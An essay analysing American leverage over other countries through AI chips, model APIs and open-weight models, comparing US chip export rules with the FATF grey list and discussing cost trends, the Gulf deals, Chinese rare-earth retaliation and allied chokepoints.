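The significance of a few months' delay is easier to judge in terms of cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Across the benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year.

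Suppose a Ghanaian ministry spends $100,000 a year on a closed model, and then has to switch to models that are three months behind in cost as well as ability. It would pay what everyone else paid three months ago, which is 13^(3/12), or about 1.9 times as much, bringing its bill to $190,000. If the models were seven months behind, it would pay 13^(7/12), or about 4.5 times as much, and its bill would be $450,000.

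The 13-fold rate is an average, and costs fall much faster soon after a score is first reached. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, ranging from 3.2-fold on one mathematics contest to 1,000-fold.

| Fall in cost per year | Extra cost of a 3-month delay | Extra cost of a 7-month delay |
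|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (one mathematics contest) | 1.3 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 13-fold (average across five benchmarks) | 1.9 times as much | 4.5 times as much |
| 75-fold (a score just reached) | 2.9 times as much | 12 times as much |

The last figure is too high for most purposes, because the initial rate falls within those seven months. It still suggests that delay does the most harm to users who need the newest abilities, and little harm to a ministry whose work a two-year-old model could do.

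These multiples also remove the need to guess the elasticity of substitution for model APIs. In Clayton and colleagues' formula, if an input makes up 1 percent of firms' costs and its price rises 1.9-fold, the firms lose about 2.5 percent of their profits. If the price rises 4.5-fold, they lose about 6 percent. Estimates of the loss for Ghana based on guessed elasticities ranged from 2 to 11 percent.

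Actual prices don't follow the calculation exactly. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that when the model came out, Moonshot charged half as much per token for it as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. One model can use more tokens than another for the same task, so the lower price per token doesn't prove that Kimi is cheaper to use, but some customers would lose nothing by switching.

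Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because closed models also keep getting cheaper at every level of ability. Those falling prices give customers a good reason to stay with American providers while they can, but they give the providers little extra leverage, because customers could still switch to open models at a moderate cost if they were cut off.

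Some closed models have abilities that no open model has. In May 2026, for example, a British bank could not have bought an open equivalent of Mythos Preview at any price. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that it was already too late to limit such abilities to chosen users. That claim was premature. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at the time, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

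By late September, five months after Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as another model that could build complete attacks by itself. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each of six versions. From spring to autumn, then, Mythos Preview had no open substitute for building complete attacks.

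### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper AI helps laggards catch up, but it also helps leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish these two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their account, better and cheaper chips let each dollar buy more calculations, and better training methods get more model performance from each calculation.

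The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time, which helps whoever has the largest budget reach new abilities first.

Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on training and another spends $10 million. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, while computing power per dollar doubled about every two years. Together these trends cut the cost of reaching that accuracy about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the smaller developer would match the larger one's current model in about three and a half years. By then the larger developer would again have a hundredfold advantage,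 without increasing its training budget.

Pilz and colleagues expected the lead to grow if the biggest spenders also raised their budgets faster than others, and to shrink on tasks where extra ability is of no use once a model does the job well enough. Translating routine letters may be close to that point. But when defenders are trying to find software flaws before attackers do, even a small lead can decide the outcome.

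Later evidence strongly supports the access effect. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that Meta's open Llama 2 averaged 39.9 on four benchmarks, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with GPT-4o, then seven months old. The performance effect also holds, in that closed models have stayed ahead. The most capable models in AISI's cyber evaluations have consistently been closed.

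Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier has shown little of the expected widening. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Yet the average lag on Epoch AI's general index grew only from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven by July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Lambert found it "surprising" that the leaders' advantage in computing power had not widened their lead.

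Distillation and the spread of training methods between laboratories may explain some of this. Benchmarks with a ceiling would also make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. A steady lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability if progress is speeding up. Epoch AI calculated that the four-month gap in May was worth 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

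The budget calculation is irrelevant for most countries. Ghana does not have to spend $10 million on training and wait three and a half years, because Moonshot has already trained a model and released its weights for free. Pilz and colleagues recognised this exception and called it "irreversible proliferation". How far behind Ghana is depends much more on what a few developers choose to publish than on what Ghana spends.

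### Who uses Chinese open models

Nobody can count all the users of open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers don't have to tell anyone. Known users include companies and public bodies that had other choices. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. A month later Singapore's national AI programme, which had previously built on American models, chose Qwen as the basis for a new model for Southeast Asian languages.

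Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* describes how a research group at McGill University in Montreal further trained a version of Qwen on 20 African languages. An API customer can't easily do this. Some providers let customers adjust a model, but the adjusted model stays on the provider's servers, and customers lose it if they lose their account.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, gives a rough idea of how much people use hosted Chinese open models. These models handled about 13 percent of the service's text on average in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so the share among ordinary businesses was probably lower.

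Open models seem to be strongest in companies' routine work. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert predicts that they will take a growing share of repetitive automation, while the best closed models will keep opening up more valuable tasks that many customers will pay for. If so, an American cut-off would interrupt the most advanced work of a country that had adopted open models, but leave its routine work largely intact.

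### Do restrictions drive countries to open models?

Rohozinski, a fellow at the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that Washington is creating the alternatives it fears. He says that adding a country to a sanctions list strengthens the case for stablecoins, and that "every time Washington tightens chip export controls, it strengthens the case for DeepSeek." Allies, like poorer countries, have reason to worry because an American president can change the terms on which they use American models. Rohozinski points to Switzerland, which published its own open model, Apertus, in September 2025.

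An open model is harder to control than a stablecoin in one respect, because nobody can freeze a downloaded model the way an issuer can freeze a stablecoin. But running a large model requires chips that the United States controls, while a stablecoin user needs only a phone.

There is stronger evidence that the switch is happening than that restrictions are causing it. Airbnb chose Qwen without facing any restrictions. Low prices and the freedom to adapt a model would attract users even without threats from Washington. Restrictions matter more to governments, which may pay for a worse model as insurance. The French reaction to the order of 12 June fits Rohozinski's account better than anything companies have done.

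American chip controls may also have helped to keep Chinese models open. They are one reason Chinese developers are short of chips, and a developer with too few chips to serve its customers loses less by giving its model away. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines.

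### What could close the escape route

Moonshot's difficulty also shows the limits of downloading a model. The weights are free, but every additional user takes up processing time, and AI agents can work day and night. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. A government needs little hardware for help with a few thousand documents, but it would need far more chips to run agents in every ministry and hospital.

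Access to future open models is less secure than access to those already released. The strongest open models come from a few companies, most of them Chinese, that decide whether to publish the weights of each new model. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before it published the weights. Either company could keep its next model closed, to earn more from it or because Beijing told it to. Lambert thinks the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

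If Kimi K3.1 Pro were the last strong open model, its users would be about 15 months behind by December 2027. If the price of a given score kept falling at the average rate of 13-fold a year, they could be paying about 25 times the going price for the same score. Amazon's Ergo reduces this risk, because users would be only about six months behind if Amazon kept publishing open models. But Washington has more influence over Amazon than over Moonshot, so a country that fears an American cut-off can't rely on Amazon. Beijing would also gain some leverage over countries that had built everything on Chinese models. It could withhold new versions but, like Washington, couldn't withdraw a model already released.

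### What each candidate keeps

Advanced chips keep most of their leverage. A country without them can't serve many users or train a leading model, however many weights it downloads, and good free models give it more reason to want chips. The threat of a cut-off is weaker against a country that already has some chips, because it can load a better model every few months. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls about six times as fast as the cost of computing, so most of the improvement does not require new chips. After a cut-off, Ghana's data centre would have a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but for some years it might still do more and better work each year.

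Open weights help customers that rent chips to run AI, because they can move their model to any provider with suitable hardware without rewriting software or testing a different model. The November 2026 rule also leaves room for modest use by Chinese-owned companies, since 758 H100s could hold about 20 to 40 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cloud providers still have leverage over customers that need thousands of chips at once, whether to train a model or to serve a whole country. Open weights also make no difference to a ministry whose tax records sit in an American cloud.

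Open weights reduce the leverage of frontier model APIs more than that of any other AI chokepoint. API owners can still cause a few weeks of disruption and some months of higher costs, and they can deny access to capabilities that open models don't yet have. Losing those capabilities could be serious for a bank or an intelligence agency that is defending against attackers. For routine work, a government can remove most of the risk in advance by testing an open model and keeping a copy ready.

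Regulators in large consumer markets still have power over companies that sell AI there. European regulators can fine a firm that hosts Kimi for European customers, or order a shop to stop selling a device that contains it. They have less leverage over a developer that publishes its weights and earns little in Europe, and no order can remove the copies people already have. Open weights also make Trager and colleagues' trade restrictions harder to enforce. A furniture maker that used an uncertified model through an API would have an account and invoices that an auditor could ask for, but one that ran the model on its own computers might have neither.

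## Which governments this leverage could move

Even control of advanced chips gives little power over a government that wants few of them, such as Ghana's. Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its data centres would lose tenants to competitors if they couldn't buy new chips.

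Dollar clearing affects poorer countries too, because their importers have to pay foreign suppliers and their workers abroad send money home. A chip cut-off mainly threatens governments that have committed to large data centres, have no advanced chip industry of their own, and can do little harm to the United States in return. Since January 2025, Washington has tried three times to set terms for this group.

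### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusals. All other countries, including Switzerland and Ghana, went into the middle tier.

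A middle-tier country could normally import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or 3 percent of what OpenAI now uses. Small orders did not count towards the cap, so Ghana could still have bought its 1,000 chips. A company that met American security standards could apply for a separate, much larger allowance. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American policy.

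The offer to governments resembled FATF's bargain more closely than anything the United States has tried since. It set a known cap and conditions for raising it, and the benefit went to the whole country. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as access for "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". Most of these mitigations were meant to keep chips and model weights away from thieves and from China, and a government could have earned the higher cap without regulating AI developers.

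Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the reversal partly to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

No government therefore had time to show whether it would change its policies for a higher cap. But the protests point to a weakness in the Diffusion Rule's design. The rule limited well over a hundred countries at once, including several members of the European Union, and gave them all the same complaint. FATF's grey list includes only about twenty countries at a time, so most governments have no reason to defend the ones on it.

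### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates provides the best evidence that a government will change course to get chips. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser, used Huawei equipment and owned stakes in Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that the company would pass technology to China.

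In December 2023 G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was removing Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. G42 also sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

The Trump administration replaced the caps with negotiations between governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) notes that the Emirates had committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade.

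This coercion worked. Washington made a demand that G42 could meet, and it could check whether the Huawei equipment was gone. G42 eventually got its chips, and it gave up little of lasting value because American hardware was better than what it removed. Access to chips may not have been the only reason it complied. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the Emirates are among the countries most exposed to a financial cut-off, and an Emirati company had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

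FATF was also pressing the Emirates at the same time. It put the country on its grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country had increased money-laundering investigations and improved its checks on company ownership. Any other government could read what FATF had asked for and prepare for the same demands. The G42 terms came out of private talks, so a government in Nairobi or Jakarta that wanted similar treatment would have had to guess what it would have to concede. The deal also did not require the Emirates to regulate their AI developers.

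In March 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was drafting a rule that would have turned the Gulf deals into a general policy. According to Fudan University's description of the leaked draft, orders of fewer than about 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had the easiest terms, and larger orders would have needed advance approval. For projects above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient to make "matching investment" in American AI.

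The administration had withdrawn the draft by 13 March, about a week after it became public. A White House official told the news site Axios that it did not reflect the president's position. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the think tank IFP, worried that the controls would serve as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security." That is a fair objection to the investment requirement, which lets countries buy access but excludes those that have taken AI safety seriously and have no money to invest.

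### Five countries on a list

The US Commerce Department's November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. It also restricts remote access by Chinese companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that the five countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The department gave no advance notice and invited comments only after the rule took effect.

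A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need one of these licences, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Brazil's software industry association has complained that its members face the same disadvantage (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*). Brazil's government plans to spend about 1 billion reais on computing for a national laboratory, which may need thousands of AI chips. Even with the budget and a supplier, the government could have to wait for an American licence (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*).

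The exclusion means the United States loses little by imposing the list, because its cloud companies can keep building. It also reduces the pressure on the five governments, which can still attract American data centres and the jobs that come with them. Over several years, though, it could increase American leverage by moving more of their computing into clouds that Washington can regulate through the providers' head offices.

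Malaysia complied with the rule but complained about it. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to follow the rule. The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list of the importers (AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)).

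Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said Malaysia would accept conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the American condition as requiring American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The BIS rule controls advanced chips going into Malaysia, so he may have been talking about something else in the trade negotiations. Either way, he has accepted a condition that does Malaysia little harm and refused one that would damage its relations with China.

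Singapore tried to cooperate with American export controls without enforcing them. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but his government was working on a way for America to "do its own enforcement" and was investigating Megaspeed under Singaporean law. He added that Singapore had asked the United States for information and had not received all of it (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore also wants "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

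Singapore wants to protect its reputation as well as buy chips. A government spokesperson called it "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). A grey-listed financial centre worries about its reputation in much the same way. The list may therefore have some effect on Singapore even if BIS grants every licence.

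Brazil's government was still assessing the impact the day after the announcement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). It had little to respond to, since the rule, as Queiroz notes, names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion specific to Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the reason for the restriction may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. If that is right, Brazil might be able to satisfy Washington by supervising that one site, but Washington has not publicly asked it to.

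### How the chip list differs from a grey list

Both lists name countries whose weak controls let forbidden goods or money through, but they differ in almost everything that makes a listing useful for changing policy.

| | FATF grey list | November 2026 chip list |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published thresholds, such as 20 or more poor compliance ratings | A finding of "higher-than-normal" risk |
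| Review before listing | Experts from other countries examine the laws, and the country normally gets a year to fix problems | No advance notice |
| What the country must do | An agreed action plan with deadlines | No action plan announced |
| Way off the list | An on-site assessment, then a decision by FATF's members | A change to the rule by the US government |
| Who decides | FATF's members, by consensus | The US Commerce Department |
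| Direct legal effect | None | Exporters need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned |

The chip list has more legal force than the grey list but gives governments less guidance on what to do. A finance minister whose country is on the grey list can take the action plan to parliament and say that passing these laws will end the problem, but Johari has no such document. According to Lucas, the US government has also threatened new licence requirements and trade limits against countries that allow evasion, so it is more important to know what counts as allowing it.

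Malaysia has a particular reason to doubt that compliance will be rewarded. In July 2025, after reports that Washington was preparing chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. This was the kind of legal change a controller wants, and Malaysia made it before any restriction took effect. The United States still put Malaysia on the list sixteen months later. Malaysia's enforcement may well have been poor, given that its trade minister doesn't know who imports the chips. But without a published standard, the government can't show its voters or anyone else how close it came to complying.

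BIS could fix some of this without a treaty. It could publish the conditions a listed country must meet, such as a register of large chip importers, checks on who uses its data centres, and penalties for diversion, and promise to drop the licence requirement for countries that pass an inspection. The five governments could ask for this before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. These changes would give the United States workable leverage to stop diversion. Using the same leverage to make Malaysia test AI models for dangerous abilities would be a much larger step, and other countries would have to believe that Washington cared more about the tests than about trade.

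### China can hit back

The United States would find it much harder to impose conditions on China, which controls the supply of rare earths that American industry needs. Manufacturers use these 17 metals in small amounts, above all in the powerful magnets inside electric motors, missiles and disk drives. Many countries have the ore, but China does most of the refining. According to the International Energy Agency, cited in *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba 2026), China dominates the refining of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with about 70 percent of world capacity.

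In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks carmakers were running short, and Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week. The two governments reached a truce in that dispute in the summer. On 29 September, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, including thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

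China responded ten days later by adding five more rare earths to its export controls and claiming authority over goods made abroad, much as the United States does with foreign chips. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing said it would review licence applications for the most advanced chips case by case, so it could in principle have interfered with the supply of AI processors.

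Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended its October controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026. Both suspensions were due to expire that week unless the governments extended them. The truce did not cover the April licences, so Beijing could still slow shipments.

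Rare earths meet Fishman's test of lopsided harm better than almost anything else. He compares China's rare-earth exports, worth only $3.4 billion, with a modelled loss of 2.2 percent of US GDP if Americans could not get them. That loss would be well over $600 billion, nearly 200 times what China earns from the exports. The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage because it leaves out how the United States would respond, but even a tenth of that loss would be a large one to accept for a tighter chip rule.

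Camba thinks China's leverage over rare earths will fade before American leverage over chips does. High prices and fear of another cut-off bring new suppliers into the market, and the refining methods are decades old and widely known. After China restricted Japan's supply during a dispute in 2010, some prices rose about tenfold and Japan paid for new sources abroad. Australia, Canada, Norway and the United States are now building mines and refineries. Buyers can also stockpile, and Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's worth of rare earths and magnets. Chip controls stay effective for longer because each new generation of American chips gives China more to catch up with.

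Parts of Camba's argument are weaker than others. He says a Chinese export ban would also hurt China's own magnet makers by raising prices at home. But a ban ought to leave more metal for them, so prices would rise only if traders hoarded it. He also says sales of slightly weaker chips keep China dependent, but Beijing itself has been limiting those purchases. And Japan diversified slowly. It bought about 90 percent of its rare earths from China in 2010, and more than a decade later it still bought about 60 percent there. Camba expects the new supply to reduce China's advantage only by the early 2030s, if the projects come online as planned, and concedes that heavy rare earths will take longer.

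Fishman and Camba are also measuring different things. A magnet shortage stops a car factory within weeks, while a chip shortage slows AI developers over years. Camba may be right that chip controls would win a contest lasting until 2035. But a threat that does harm sooner is better for winning a concession, and China got one three weeks after its October announcement. The American chip controls have slowed China for four years, but they haven't changed its policies and were never designed to.

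As long as China can do this kind of damage, the United States is unlikely to use chips to force AI rules on it. Rhodium already expects fear of retaliation to keep American controls looser than they could be. Each side could still offer to relax some restrictions in exchange for limits on AI that both accept, but that would be a bargain between equals, unlike FATF's relationship with Haiti or Bulgaria.

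China can also punish countries that side with Washington. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packages most of its chips. Each car needs hundreds of these cheap chips, and Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch suspended their order in November, seven weeks after issuing it.

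### Could allies press the United States?

The United States has the most control over AI chips and is home to most of the companies building the most advanced models. An international body that could influence Malaysia but not the United States would have no sway over most frontier AI development. But American companies depend on four US allies for their chips.

| Ally | What it could withhold | How soon it would hurt | Some of what it needs from the United States |
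|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Manufacturing of AI processors | Within weeks | Weapons, military support and most of TSMC's sales |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Within weeks or months | Troops and customers |
| Japan | Chemicals and other chipmaking materials | Once stocks ran out | Troops and access to the American market |
| Netherlands | EUV machines, parts and servicing | Slowly, starting with new factories | NATO and the light sources for EUV machines, which ASML makes in California |

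In theory, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands have formidable leverage over AI chip production. If South Korea stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory, Micron would be almost the only supplier left, and production of AI processors could fall by as much as 85 percent until Micron built new factories. A halt at TSMC would be worse. Dutch pressure would build more slowly because chipmakers' existing EUV machines would keep running for a while.

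Japan tried something similar in July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over compensation for wartime forced labour. It tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers bought mainly from Japan, including photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuit patterns. Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing while South Korea paid for domestic replacements and found other suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to compensate the victims through a domestic fund. By then the controls had done more to create competitors for Japanese firms than to change South Korean policy.

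The United States could also retaliate with chokepoints of its own. TSMC and Samsung can't run their factories without tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, or design chips without American software, and AI companies in all four countries need Nvidia's processors. TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from customers in North America. Each side could hurt the other, so these chokepoints fail the test that the target must suffer far more than the controller. Taiwan would have to risk its protection against an invasion to influence how California companies train their models, which is hard to imagine.

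So far Washington has put pressure on its suppliers, rather than the reverse. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China at Washington's request. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs. New production in the United States is also reducing American dependence on chips made abroad. TSMC began making Blackwell processors in Arizona in 2025, although it still makes most of them in Taiwan.

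Few people have proposed using the allies' position to make Washington regulate its AI companies. The closest proposal is probably *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) suggest that a growing coalition could use trade restrictions and other penalties to deter any country, including superpowers. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would have a similar result if members applied it literally, because they would have to withhold lithography machines and memory chips from an uncertified United States, but they would be much more likely to find a reason to certify the country.

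Using the same inputs only to deter an American cut-off is more modest and easier to defend. If the four allies agreed to respond jointly if the US cut off any one of them, they could make a cut-off less likely without demanding anything else. A law adopted in 2023 already allows the EU to restrict exports in response to economic coercion. Such an agreement would protect the allies' access to AI, but it would not give them a say over how OpenAI or Anthropic develops it. For that, they would have to rely on Washington accepting limits for its own reasons, such as keeping foreign customers.

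FATF has not solved this problem either. It has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never the United States. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency of company ownership, because investigators often could not find out who really owned an American shell company. A smaller country with enough such ratings would have faced an action plan. Congress did not pass a law requiring companies to report their real owners until January 2021. Campaigners used the poor rating to argue for the law, so the review may have had some influence. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States from the requirement.
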